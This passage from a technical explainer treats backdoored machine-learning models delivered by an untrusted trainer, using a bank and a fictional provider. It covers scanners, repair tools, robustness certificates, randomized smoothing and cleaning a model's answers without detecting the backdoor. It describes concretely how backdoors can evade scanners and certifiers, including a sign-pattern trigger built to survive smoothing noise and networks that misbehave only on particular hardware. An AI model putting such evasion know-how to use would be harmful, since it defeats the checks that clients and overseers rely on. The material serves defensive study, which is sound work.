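The theorem assumes that the client has the weights, knows the training procedure and holds as many labelled examples as the attacker used. Before an incident, however, the bank knows of no triggers. Kaneko tried to supply them with Piccolo, which reconstructs possible triggers from the model itself, and tested it on backdoors that fired only if an input contained all of $k$ secret strings. For $k$ up to 2, Piccolo's examples worked as well as correctly labelled ones. For $k=10$, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. These backdoors also made the model print a fixed phrase, which made triggers easy to recognise, whereas a loan approval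 that Snoogle has sold looks like any other approval.

The theorem doesn't apply when the trainer writes the backdoor directly into the model. Data poisoning works only if a learning algorithm can discover the backdoor rule from examples, and then a second learner can discover it too. If Snoogle copies in a signature check or chooses the random weights of a Fourier network, the model doesn't have to learn the rule from examples, so the rule can be as hard to learn as cryptography allows. The theorem therefore helps a client who trusts the trainer but doubts the data. A client who distrusts the trainer can't tell from the finished file whether the trainer poisoned the data or wrote the backdoor in directly.

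### Whether to repair every model or only flagged ones

Li and colleagues argue that clients should repair a model only after a scanner has flagged it, because repair can damage a clean model. They applied five repair tools to a clean CIFAR-10 classifier, then to classifiers with twelve kinds of backdoor. The defender had 100 clean images per class.

| Repair tool | Method | Accuracy lost on the clean model (percentage points) | Highest attack success left |
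|---|---|---|---|
| MCR | Combines the model with a fine-tuned copy | 0.4 | 98% |
| NAD | Imitates a fine-tuned copy | 0.6 | 71% |
| ARGD | Also imitates a fine-tuned copy | 3.4 | 10% |
| I-BAU | Trains against worst-case changes to the input | 6.8 | 34% |
| ANP | Prunes units | 18.8 | 47% |

The two tools that did the least harm to the clean model also left the most dangerous backdoors. Some defences did much more damage in *SoK*'s tests on clean CIFAR-100 models, where average accuracy was 39.6% after I-BAU and 68.3% after NAD, compared with 82.4% after the least harmful defence.

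Li and colleagues' own tool uses a trigger that a scanner has reconstructed. It adjusts the network's internal activations until their distribution is the same for pictures with that trigger as for clean ones. On a model with a BadNets patch, this lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the tool does nothing if the scanner misses the backdoor, and it may correct the wrong thing if the reconstruction is poor.

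Choudhary and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. Because their backdoor evades scanners, they want researchers to develop repairs that don't require finding a backdoor first. But their experiments don't show that current tools can do this, since ordinary fine-tuning weakened their backdoor only in some cases.

Whether to scan or repair first depends on the attacker. Suppose that a platform receives 1,000 models, ten of them backdoored, and uses Wang and colleagues' scanner with the detection rates from 2022. It would flag about nine of the backdoored models and about 112 clean ones. Repairing only the flagged models would spare nearly 880 clean models an unnecessary repair but miss about one backdoor. That is worthwhile if the attackers ignore the scanner. If they have all tuned their models to pass the scan, the platform could miss all ten backdoors and repair only clean models.

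A clean scan is therefore a poor reason for a client that distrusts its trainer to skip repair. But Snoogle can also test its backdoor against public repair tools, so repairing every model isn't safe either unless the repair comes with a proof.

### What to believe after a clean scan

Suppose the bank puts the chance of a backdoor at 10% and uses a scanner suited to the model. If the scanner flags 91.3% of backdoored models and 11.3% of clean ones, a pass lowers the chance to about 1%. If it flags 22% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones, an advantage of only 0.12, a pass lowers the chance to about 9%. If backdoored models pass as often as clean ones, the chance stays at 10%.

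The first figure applies to a trainer who copied a standard attack without checking the result, on data similar to that used in the tests. Passing several public scanners gives little assurance against a more careful trainer, who could have tuned the model to pass all of them. A scanner that Snoogle didn't know about when it delivered the model would be more informative. The bank therefore has reason to keep the file and scan it again when new tools appear, although even new scanners wouldn't help against the Fourier backdoor.

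## What a robustness certificate is worth when the trainer is untrusted

A *robustness certificate* is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer to every input within a stated distance of a given one. To the bank, this sounds better than a clean scan because Snoogle's business relies on small changes that flip a decision. A proof that no small change can flip it would end that business even if no one found the backdoor.

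Researchers usually design certificates with an honest trainer in mind. An honestly trained classifier that does well on ordinary inputs is mostly right about nearby inputs too, so a proof that its answer stays the same is nearly a proof that it stays right. A malicious trainer can produce a classifier whose answer provably stays the same but is wrong, and can also make certificates hard to obtain.

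A *certifier* is a program that takes a model, an input and a distance, and certifies the answer or declines. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a certifier *sound* if everything it certifies is true and *complete* if it certifies everything that is true. Many practical certifiers are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes decline even when the model is robust.

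### Why a sound certifier must decline honest models

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues argue that undetectable backdoors are an obstacle to certification. Suppose an honest training method produces models with no adversarial examples within distance $\gamma$, and Snoogle can produce a backdoored version in which every input has a trigger within $\gamma$, but which no efficient test can tell from the honest one. Let $C$ be any efficient, sound certifier for distance $\gamma$.

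1. In the backdoored model, every input has a neighbour within $\gamma$ that gets the opposite answer. Because $C$ is sound, it must decline every input.
2. Anyone can use $C$ as a backdoor detector: draw an input from $D$, run $C$ on the model at that input, and report "honest" if $C$ certifies the answer.
3. If $C$ certifies honest models with probability $a$, it does so for backdoored ones with probability 0, so the detector's advantage is $a$.
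4. No efficient detector has more than negligible advantage, so $a$ is negligible.

$C$ therefore certifies almost no honest models, even though a certificate would be true for all of them. If it certified 90% of them, it would be a backdoor detector with advantage 0.9. Even if $C$ wrongly certifies 0.1% of backdoored models, it can certify at most 0.1% of honest ones, plus a negligible amount.

### What the certifier is allowed to see

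The argument requires a backdoor that is undetectable to someone with the same kind of access as the certifier. For black-box access, the signature backdoor meets that condition for every training method, and the simpler secret checksum gives the same result without any unproven assumption. Suppose that an honest provider delivers a classifier that refuses every applicant. This classifier is perfectly robust because its output never changes. But a certifier that can only submit applications can't rule out a hidden checksum, so it can't soundly certify the classifier for distances large enough to include the checksum's triggers.

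Anyone who can read the file would see at once that the classifier refuses everybody. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues write that their reasoning covers any robust learning algorithm, existing or future. That is right for black-box certifiers, but for a certifier that reads the weights, it holds only for training methods that allow a white-box undetectable backdoor. Researchers have built such backdoors for only a few kinds of model.

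If an efficient, sound certifier accepts most models from some training method, then nobody can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in that method's models with triggers inside the certified distance, because the certifier would detect it. Some researchers design a training method and a matching certifier together. Without having to trust Snoogle, the bank could ask it to use such a method, then run the certifier on each application as it arrives. A triggered application would fail certification, because the original application lies within the certified distance and gets the opposite answer.

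Exact certification is hard to scale. It is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) reported in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations.

Certifiers also have bugs, which a malicious trainer can look for. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. They rewarded each network for mislabelling a few chosen inputs and for resisting attack everywhere else, so that the usual searches would miss the planted counterexamples. Three leading certifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, wrongly verified some of these networks. A version of the test is now part of the field's annual competition. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition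 (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every problem in this version has a counterexample, so any claim to have verified one probably means a bug.

Even a certifier without bugs proves a property of an ideal network that computes with exact numbers. Real computers round, so $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues built networks that use such differences to detect a particular machine and misbehave only on it. All the certifiers they tested missed this. The bank would have to certify the model as its own hardware computes it, which Szász and colleagues argue is much harder.

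Finally, an attacker may want certification to fail. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes backdoored models that have normal accuracy and certified robustness on ordinary inputs, but their certified robustness falls by up to 85 percentage points on triggered ones. If the bank sends every uncertified application to a human, an attacker could use such a backdoor to overload its staff.

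### Whether the honest models were robust to begin with

The argument also assumes that the honest method produces robust models. If it doesn't, a certifier that declines them is simply doing its job.

This is a problem for the white-box version. The low backdoor strength that Bogdanov and colleagues report implies that small input changes can fool honestly trained Fourier networks too, so no sound certifier should accept those networks. Honestly trained ReLU networks have a similar weakness.

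If honest models were robust and backdoored ones were not, an exhaustive search for adversarial examples would tell them apart, however long it took. A statistically undetectable backdoor, meaning one that can't be detected even with unlimited computation, can therefore only introduce weaknesses that honest models almost always have already.

Networks scrambled by indistinguishability obfuscation might satisfy both. A provider could train a robust network and then scramble it without changing its answers, and nobody could efficiently distinguish the result from a scrambled backdoored network. But a client that wants certificates can easily refuse scrambled networks. The obstacle is therefore serious for a bank that reaches its model through Snoogle's web service, and much less so for a bank that holds the file and can choose the training method.

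### Randomized smoothing

One popular method gets around the obstacle by certifying a different classifier from the one delivered. In *randomized smoothing*, the client adds random noise to the input many times, runs the delivered classifier $f$ on each noisy copy, and answers with the most common label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr[f(x+\varepsilon)=c], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

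Each entry of $\varepsilon$ is an independent normal number with standard deviation $\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues proved that if $f$ gives the winning label to a share $p > \tfrac12$ of the noisy copies, then $g$ gives that same label to every input closer to $x$ than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

$\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution is at most $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33, because 99% of draws are below about 2.33.

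The proof for two labels looks for the worst possible $f$. Suppose that somebody moves the input from $x$ to $x+\delta$. Among all classifiers that approve a share $p$ of the noisy copies of $x$, the one that approves the fewest noisy copies of $x+\delta$ has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. To approve a share $p$ around $x$, this boundary has to lie at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. Moving the input towards it by $\|\delta\|$ leaves a share of

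$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\| < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The same flat boundary shows that the radius can't be any larger if $p$ is all that the client knows about $f$.

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.326$, or about 1.16. If somebody moves the input by a distance of 1, at least 63% of the noisy copies still get the original label.

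The client has to estimate $p$ by sampling. If 688 noisy copies all get the same label, the client can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.99. For photographs with brightness values between 0 and 1, Cohen and colleagues note that a distance of 1 is enough to change 100 pixels by 25 of the 255 brightness levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

Some backdoors need only changes much smaller than this radius. Writing a 512-bit signature into the lowest bits of 512 pixel values changes the image by at most $\sqrt{512}/255$, or about 0.09. The noise also destroys the signature, so the backdoor's signature check almost never succeeds on the noisy copies.

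This doesn't contradict the obstacle, because the bank has certified the smoothed classifier $g$, not Snoogle's $f$, which still has its backdoor. But the bank has to add the noise itself. If Snoogle offered an already smoothed classifier through its web service, it could attach the signature check outside the smoothing, and the bank would again be using a classifier with a backdoor.

Smoothing lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a smoothed classifier with $\sigma = 0.25$ got 67% of pictures right, and 49% both right and certified to a radius of 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, it got 44% right, and only 12% both right and certified to a radius of 3. These results are from 2019, but larger radii still require more noise or more agreement among the noisy copies.

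### A valid certificate for a wrong answer

The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, so it holds for a maliciously trained model too. For the same reason, it can't guarantee that the answer is right.

Suppose Snoogle wants the bank to approve an application $x^*$ that it should refuse, so Snoogle makes the model approve $x^*$ and everything around it. The bank adds noise with $\sigma = 0.5$, and the model approves 99% of the noisy copies. The certified radius is 1.16, the same as it would be for a deserving applicant with the same approval rate. The certificate correctly guarantees that no change smaller than 1.16 will alter the smoothed answer, even though that answer is wrong.

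For large inputs, Snoogle would ruin the model's accuracy by corrupting a whole ball wide enough to hold the noisy copies of $x^*$, because the ball would also contain many unrelated photographs. The noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt d$ for an input with $d$ values, which is about 194 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph, and two such photographs are at most 388 apart and usually much closer. Snoogle can instead recognise the noisy copies, for example by averaging neighbouring pixels to remove most of the noise and comparing the result with $x^*$. Ordinary photographs would almost never match.

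The bank can't find the problem by measuring *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a large enough radius. This is an average over $D$, so a few corrupted neighbourhoods hardly affect it.

A targeted region like this suits the tax authority's hidden list of favoured people better than Snoogle's loan service, because the trainer has to know $x^*$ before delivery. But an attacker may not need to control training. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues cite work by Schneider and colleagues showing that poisoned data can defeat smoothing when the training algorithm has not been tampered with. *RAB* (2020) offers smoothing-based certificates against poisoned data, but they apply to models trained with a special robust procedure, which an untrusted trainer could falsely claim to have used.

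### The 2022 defence

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues nevertheless proposed smoothing as a defence that the client applies each time it uses the model. Their version works on scores between −1 and 1 instead of labels. Let $f^*(x)$ be the average true label of applications like $x$, so a value of 0.8 means that the bank ought to approve 90% of them. The delivered model $h$ tries to predict $f^*$, and the bank replaces it with its average over nearby inputs:

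$$\tilde h(x) = \mathbb E[h(x+\varepsilon)], \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The theorem makes two assumptions about the world and none about $h$. The true score must change slowly, by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and inputs must be spread evenly over some region of finite volume. Then

$$|\tilde h(x)-\tilde h(y)| \le \frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-y\| \quad\text{and}\quad \text{error}(\tilde h) \le \text{error}(h) + 2L\sigma\sqrt d,$$

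where the error is the average distance between the predicted and the true score.

The left-hand bound limits how much a small change to the input can move the score. It holds because the noisy copies of $x$ and $y$ come from two normal distributions that overlap heavily when $x$ and $y$ are close, so averages over them can't differ by much. The published proof drops a term at this step, but the bound still holds. Using the overlap of the two distributions improves the constant from $e\sqrt2 \approx 3.84$ to about 0.8.

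The right-hand bound limits the damage to accuracy. Averaging redistributes the errors of $h$ without adding to them. The true score at a noisy copy of $x$ differs from the true score at $x$ by at most $L$ times the length of the noise, and that length averages at most $\sigma\sqrt d$. The factor of 2 allows for inputs near the edge of the region.

Only the accuracy bound depends on the assumptions about the world. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out that the bank can therefore try smoothing safely, because the scores are certain to vary slowly and the bank can use its own trusted examples to check whether they are still accurate. By their formula, estimating one score with 95% confidence takes about 74,000 noisy copies to get within 0.01, or about 740 to get within 0.1, regardless of the input's size.

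The paper's example sets $L = d^{-3/4}$ and $\sigma = \epsilon d^{1/4}$, where $\epsilon$ is the original model's error. Smoothing then at most triples the error, and an attacker has to flip on the order of $\sqrt d$ input bits to move the score by more than ¼. Because of its constants, however, the published bound at $\epsilon = 0.05$ doesn't rule out a single flipped bit moving the score that far until the input has about 9 billion bits. With the better constant, the threshold is about 17 million bits.

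Even when a score changes slowly with the input, a small change can flip a yes-or-no decision based on it. If the bank approves every score above zero, a tiny change to the application can get an applicant at −0.01 approved. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues work with scores because, in high dimensions, most inputs lie fairly close to the boundary of any useful yes-or-no classifier. The bank could send applications with scores near zero to a human reviewer.

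### Noise against triggers

This works better when the trigger is small compared with the noise. If the bank knows how far Snoogle's triggers move an input, it can neutralise them by choosing a much larger $\sigma$, but Snoogle can use larger triggers if it knows $\sigma$. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues say error-correcting codes would let a version of their signature backdoor survive the noise, as long as the trigger is much larger than $\sigma$.

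The attacker may have to give up very little. Suppose, for example, that Snoogle picks a secret pattern of plus and minus signs, one for each of the $d = 150,528$ values in a colour photograph. Its trigger raises or lowers each value by 4 brightness levels according to the pattern, which most people wouldn't notice. The changes add up to a total distance of about 6.1. The model contains a unit that multiplies each value by its sign in the pattern, adds the results and divides the sum by $\sqrt d$. The trigger raises the unit's result by about 6.1. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ shifts it by only about 0.5, because random changes mostly cancel out, and the photograph itself contributes about another 0.5.

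If the backdoor fires whenever the total exceeds 3, it fires on all but about one in 100,000 noisy copies of a triggered photograph, and on only about one in 100,000 noisy copies of an ordinary one. The smoothed answer for the triggered photograph is therefore the one Snoogle chose. The classifier will almost certainly give that answer on all 688 of the bank's noisy copies, so the bank will also get its certificate with a radius of 1.16.

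Someone who reads the weights could spot this unit, but black-box tests would almost certainly miss it. The bank would need $\sigma$ above 2.6 to certify a radius larger than 6.1 at $p = 0.99$, and the ImageNet classifier was already wrong more than half the time at $\sigma = 1$. Vafa notes in his MIT lecture that a smoothed model with unlimited noise gives every input the same answer.

A trigger is harder to hide in a short input. On a loan form with 20 numbers, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, a trigger of the same total size would have to shift every number by about 1.4 standard deviations. For an applicant's age, that could mean a change of 20 years, which somebody might notice.

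The bank might keep $\sigma$ secret until after delivery, but Snoogle would still have to know roughly how much noise to expect. Smoothing works well only if the model does well on noisy inputs, which usually requires training it on them.

Some triggers are large. A sticker covering 20 by 20 pixels that changes each colour value by half its range moves the picture a Euclidean distance of about 17, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) says that certificates don't cover physical triggers, or triggers that are small under a distance measure other than the one certified. It adds that some small changes should change the answer, since a short line across the top of a handwritten 1 can turn it into a 7. The 2022 theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the true score changes slowly. A lending rule with a strict age limit would violate that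 assumption.

### Why the 2024 paper rejects smoothing

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2022 paper, conclude that smoothing is not an effective defence against malicious backdoors. The 2022 paper had already warned that smoothing does not give absolute immunity. The two papers' results are compatible, but they differ in what the client may assume about the model near the input.

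The 2022 defence helps if the delivered model is mostly right around the original application and the trigger changes the application by much less than the noise does. The noisy copies of the triggered application then largely overlap with those of the original, so the smoothed score stays close to a correct one. The theorem does not guarantee that the model is mostly right around any particular application, because it bounds the error only on average over $D$.

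In the 2024 paper's setting, the attacker can choose the application $x^*$ and corrupt the model's answers throughout its neighbourhood, and the defence must still give a good answer. A method that queries the model only near $x^*$ can't do this without another source of information, because Snoogle controls every answer it receives. The 2024 defences instead spread their queries over the whole distribution, where a model with low loss can't be wrong very often.

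The 2024 standard is the right one for a client with an untrusted trainer, because a trainer who can write anything into the file has no reason to leave the classifier's outputs on nearby inputs correct. Smoothing is still useful for removing brittle triggers that depend on exact digits, including the basic signature backdoor, which forces the attacker to use larger or more elaborate ones. The bank can smooth the classifier with black-box access and measure the loss of accuracy on its own examples.

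### Distant inputs that look the same to the model

A robustness certificate limits how much the output can change when the input changes a little, but it doesn't prevent two very different inputs from getting almost the same output. The deep networks of Bogdanov and colleagues are an example. Their later layers can't stretch distances by much, and limiting this stretching is a standard way to certify robustness to small changes. Yet the key holder can add a secret vector to any input to produce a distant input with almost the same output.

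A company that compares photographs to verify identities might hold a valid certificate that slight changes in lighting won't affect a match. The certificate would not be evidence against a planted false match between two different people. Ruling that out would require a proof that different inputs always give clearly different outputs. No sound certifier could prove this for these networks, because even honestly trained ones give nearly the same output for some pairs of different inputs.

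## Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid the weakness of randomized smoothing by querying the model across the whole data distribution instead of near one input. They then compute the answer they want from the model's responses, without checking whether the model has a backdoor. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there weren't any. The comparison comes from Or Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors.

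This works only if the true labels follow a rule that relates the label of one input to the labels of others. The theorems cover only a few such rules, but they hold even against backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

### An adding program that makes mistakes

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs with bugs. Suppose that a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo 10,000, keeping only the last four digits, and gives a wrong answer on 15% of inputs. Vafa uses the sum 595 + 1431 as an example. If the program is wrong on that particular sum, running it again gives the same wrong answer. The user can instead pick a random number, say 208, and make three calls:

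1. Add 208 to 595, which gives 803.
2. Subtract 208 from 1431, which gives 1223.
3. Add the two results, which gives 2026.

The random number cancels out, so the result is right whenever all three calls are right. Each call has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 45%. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result. With 1,001 repetitions, the chance that the most common result is wrong is less than 1 in 1,000.

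A problem is *randomly self-reducible* if anyone can work out the answer to a given case from the answers to random cases. The user in this example gets the right sum without learning which sums the program gets wrong.

The example assumes that errors fall at random, but a malicious programmer could choose where they fall. The first call always includes the number 595, so the programmer could make that call fail every time by making the program fail whenever 595 appears, which affects only a tiny share of all inputs. A defence against an untrusted trainer therefore needs each query, taken on its own, to have the same distribution as an ordinary input. The trainer can then spoil many queries only by making the model wrong on many ordinary inputs, which an accuracy test would reveal.

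### What counts as a clean answer

The bank can't insist on a correct decision for every application, since no classifier achieves that. It can insist on a decision that Snoogle had no part in choosing. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues turn this into a definition. A *mitigator* is an efficient algorithm that can query the delivered model $\tilde f$ and draw trusted examples from $D$. For each $D$ there is a *canonical distribution* $\mathcal G_D$ of clean models. The mitigator is secure if, for every $\tilde f$ with loss at most $\varepsilon_0$,

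- its output has almost the same distribution as a model drawn from $\mathcal G_D$, and
- its output has loss at most $\varepsilon_1$, except with negligible probability.

$\mathcal G_D$ may depend on the data distribution, but it must be the same for every $\tilde f$. The bank ends up with nearly the same result whether Snoogle delivers an honest model or a backdoored one, as long as both have low enough loss. Replacing the trainer's choice with a standard one is called *canonicalization*. Vafa describes it with a simulator, an algorithm that produces almost the same answers as the mitigator without access to the delivered model.

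The canonical distribution might be the distribution of models the bank would have got by running an honest training algorithm itself. A model drawn from it makes mistakes and may have adversarial examples, but it contains nothing that Snoogle planted. Similarly, people accept differentially private statistics because the published figures would have been nearly the same without their data.

For a whole model, "almost the same" means that the total variation distance between the output's distribution and that of a canonical model is negligible, so even a test with unlimited computing power could not tell them apart. The definition can be looser for a numerical score. For every input, including one the attacker picks, the cleaned score must lie within $\delta$ of the canonical one, except with negligible probability.

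The guarantee holds only if $\tilde f$ has low loss and $D$ belongs to a family with the right structure. The bank can check the loss on its own trusted examples. The structural condition is an assumption about loans and borrowers, not about Snoogle, and the bank usually has to justify it from general knowledge, though a few examples can sometimes confirm it when the labels are nearly linear. If the assumption is false, the guarantee no longer applies, and the cleaned model's accuracy on test examples does not generally reveal the problem.

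### Rebuilding the whole classifier

The global mitigator works on inputs made of $n$ yes-or-no answers, written as $+1$ and $-1$. For any set $S$ of questions, the *parity* $\chi_S(x)$ is the product of the answers to those questions. Every function of the answers is a weighted sum of parities:

$$f(x) = \sum_S \hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x), \qquad \hat f(S) = \mathbb E[f(x)\,\chi_S(x)],$$

where the average runs over all possible inputs. The *Fourier coefficient* $\hat f(S)$ measures how closely $f$ follows the parity of $S$.

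Take a rule that approves a loan if at least two of three answers are favourable. It equals

$$\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3.$$

If the form has another 97 questions that don't affect the decision, there are $2^{100}$ parities, and all but these four have a coefficient of zero. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1, as they do for every function whose values are $\pm1$.

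A function is *$\tau$-heavy* if each of its coefficients is either zero or at least $\tau$ in size, ignoring the sign. The loan rule is ½-heavy. If the true labels are close to some $\tau$-heavy function, the bank can clean the model as follows:

1. Query the delivered model to list the parities on which it has large coefficients.
2. Discard the model. For each parity on the list, estimate a new coefficient from trusted examples, by averaging $y\,\chi_S(x)$.
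3. Add up the listed parities with their new coefficients. For a yes-or-no decision, take the sign of the total.

The first step uses an algorithm that Goldreich and Levin published in 1989. Checking $2^{100}$ parities one at a time is impossible, so the algorithm sorts them into groups according to which of the first $k$ questions they include. For the group that includes exactly the questions in $A$, the squared coefficients add up to

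$$\mathbb E\big[\tilde f(u,z)\,\tilde f(u',z)\,\chi_A(u)\,\chi_A(u')\big].$$

Here $u$ and $u'$ are two independent sets of random answers to the first $k$ questions, and $z$ is a single set of random answers to the rest, used in both queries. The algorithm estimates this average for each group, drops every group whose total is too small for it to contain a large coefficient, and splits the remaining groups according to the next question. Because the squared coefficients add up to at most 1, few groups remain after each round.

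The bank couldn't do this with its old applications, because two applications rarely have all the same later answers. The bank needs labels for inputs it makes up, and Snoogle's model can provide them even if the model is not trustworthy.

### Why the trainer's choices disappear

Let $h$ be the heavy function that the true labels nearly follow. Under the theorem's assumptions, $h$ and $\tilde f$ each have an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon_0 \le (\tau/6)^2$. The root-mean-square distance between them is then at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon_0} \le \tau/3$. The squared differences between their coefficients add up to the square of that distance, so no coefficient differs by more than $\tau/3$.

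A parity whose coefficient in $h$ has size at least $\tau$ therefore has a coefficient of size at least $2\tau/3$ in the delivered model, while a parity whose coefficient in $h$ is zero has one of size at most $\tau/3$. A cutoff of $\tau/2$ separates the two cases, so the first step produces the same list for every model that is accurate enough. Snoogle can change the sizes of the coefficients, but the bank discards them and uses only the list and the trusted examples in the later steps.

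The accuracy condition is essential to this argument. Suppose $h$ has two coefficients of size exactly $\tau$ and the bank tolerates an error of $\tau^2$. Snoogle could then leave out either parity, and its choice would decide which one is missing from the cleaned model.

The heavy functions include every $\pm1$ function that depends on at most $d$ of the answers, and every decision tree of depth at most $d$. For these, $\tau = 2^{1-d}$. When $d$ is about $\log_2 n$, mitigation takes polynomial time. The standard method for learning such functions from random examples takes time of order $n^{\log n}$, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists. With 128 questions and trees of depth 7, the standard method has to estimate about 100 billion coefficients, while the mitigator's list has at most 4,096 parities. Mitigation therefore has an advantage over retraining here, at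 least in computing time.

But it requires extremely high accuracy. For yes-or-no labels, the delivered model may be wrong on at most a fraction $(\tau/12)^2$ of inputs. Since $\tau$ can't exceed 1, this limit is never more than 0.7%, so a model that is 90% accurate, like the tax authority's, can't qualify whatever rule the labels follow. The limit is 0.17% for the rule with three questions and less than two inputs in a million for the trees of depth 7. The true labels have to follow the heavy function just as closely, so a few borderline cases that experts would decide either way could break the condition.

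The theorem also assumes that every combination of answers is equally likely. This is false for loan applications, because people who say they have a job are more likely to say they have an income.

### Cleaning a single answer

Vafa introduces local mitigation, which cleans the answer for a single input $x^*$, with polynomials over a finite field. Here that means arithmetic modulo a prime. Suppose that the inputs are pairs of numbers modulo 11 and that the true rule is

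$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2 + 3x_1 + 5 \pmod{11}.$$

The client knows only that the rule is a polynomial of degree at most 2. The client wants the rule's value at $x^* = (2,5)$, which is 10, but the trainer has made the model output 4 there.

The client picks a random direction, say $(3,1)$, and takes one, two and three steps from $x^*$:

| Steps $t$ | Point | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 6) | 6 |
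| 2 | (8, 7) | 8 |
| 3 | (0, 8) | 5 |

Along any line, a polynomial of degree 2 in many variables becomes a polynomial $p(t)$ of degree at most 2 in the single variable $t$, and three values determine it. Its value at the starting point is

$$p(0) = 3p(1) - 3p(2) + p(3) = 18 - 24 + 5 = -1,$$

which is 10 modulo 11. The client has recovered the true answer without using the model's answer at $x^*$.

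Each of the three points is equally likely to be any of the 121 inputs, because the direction is random and the arithmetic wraps around. If the model is wrong on at most 1/9 of inputs, all three answers are right with probability at least $1 - 3 \times \tfrac19 = \tfrac23$. The client repeats this along new lines and takes the most common result. The trainer would have to corrupt more than 1/9 of inputs to control the answer at $x^*$, and a basic accuracy test would expose that.

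For degree $d$, the client needs $d+1$ points on each line, and the model may be wrong on at most $1/(3(d+1))$ of inputs. Neither requirement depends on the number of variables. A polynomial of degree 2 in 100 variables has 5,151 coefficients, so learning it from scratch takes thousands of examples, but the client still needs only three queries per line.

### Choosing points when inputs don't wrap around

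The method above fails for most models, which take real numbers within some range. If the client adds a random step to $x^*$, the new point may fall outside the range, where nobody has tested the model. Even if the point stays inside, its distribution depends on $x^*$, so an attacker who chooses $x^*$ can predict where the queries will probably land and corrupt the model there.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues solve this with a *correlated sampling lemma*. It applies if the inputs are spread evenly over a bounded convex region $X$ in $n$ dimensions, meaning a region that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The procedure has three steps:

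1. Pick a point $x$ at random from $X$.
2. Draw the line from $x^*$ through $x$ to the edge of $X$, and call its length $t$.
3. Pick a second point $x'$ on this line, at a distance $r'$ from $x^*$ drawn with probability density $n r^{n-1}/t^n$.

Each of the two points is then uniformly distributed over $X$, although together they always lie on a line with $x^*$.

The distribution of $x'$ along the line must match how volume grows with distance from $x^*$. In a narrow cone with its tip at $x^*$, the volume within distance $r$ of the tip is proportional to $r^n$, so in high dimensions almost all of the cone lies near its far end. In 100 dimensions, half of the points must fall in the outermost 0.7% of the line. Picking $x'$ evenly along the line would let Snoogle spoil many of the queries. Suppose that $X$ is a ball in 100 dimensions and $x^*$ is its centre. Half of the choices of $x'$ would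 then fall within half the radius. That inner ball holds only $2^{-100}$ of the volume, so Snoogle could corrupt all of it, and spoil half of the queries, without any measurable loss of accuracy.

### The linear theorem

If the true score is a linear function of the input plus a constant, it changes at a steady rate along the line. Let $y$ and $y'$ be the model's scores at distances $r$ and $r'$ from $x^*$. Extending the straight line back to distance zero gives the estimate

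$$(1-\lambda)\,y + \lambda\,y', \qquad \lambda = \frac{r}{r-r'}.$$

In high dimensions, both points are usually far from $x^*$ and close to each other, so small errors grow. If their distances from $x^*$ are 0.995 and 0.985, $\lambda$ is 99.5, and an error of 0.0001 in $y'$ moves the estimate by about 0.01. The mitigator therefore keeps a pair only if $|\lambda|$ is at most $4n$, and takes the median of the estimates from the remaining pairs.

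The theorem assumes that both the model's scores and a linear function lie within $\delta/20n$ of the true labels, except on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs that is at most 1%. On those inputs, the model's answers can be anything. For every $x^*$, the cleaned score then lies within $\delta$ of the linear function's value, except with negligible probability. The proof goes as follows:

- On good inputs, the model lies within $\delta/10n$ of the linear function. The sizes of the two weights add up to at most $9n$, so the estimate is off by at most $0.9\delta$.
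- At most 4% of all pairs include a bad input. The spacing rule might keep only one pair in eight, so in the worst case 32% of the kept pairs are bad. That is less than half, so the median still lies among the good estimates.

The mitigator uses no trusted examples, and the number of queries depends only on the chance of failure the bank will accept. With 6,400 queries, that chance is below 0.0002, whether the input has ten numbers or ten million.

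This defense again requires a very accurate model. If inputs have 100 numbers and the bank wants a cleaned score within 0.1 of the right one, the model must already be accurate to $0.1/2{,}000 = 0.00005$ on 99% of inputs. To protect the inputs that Snoogle might target, the bank must demand 2,000 times more accuracy everywhere else.

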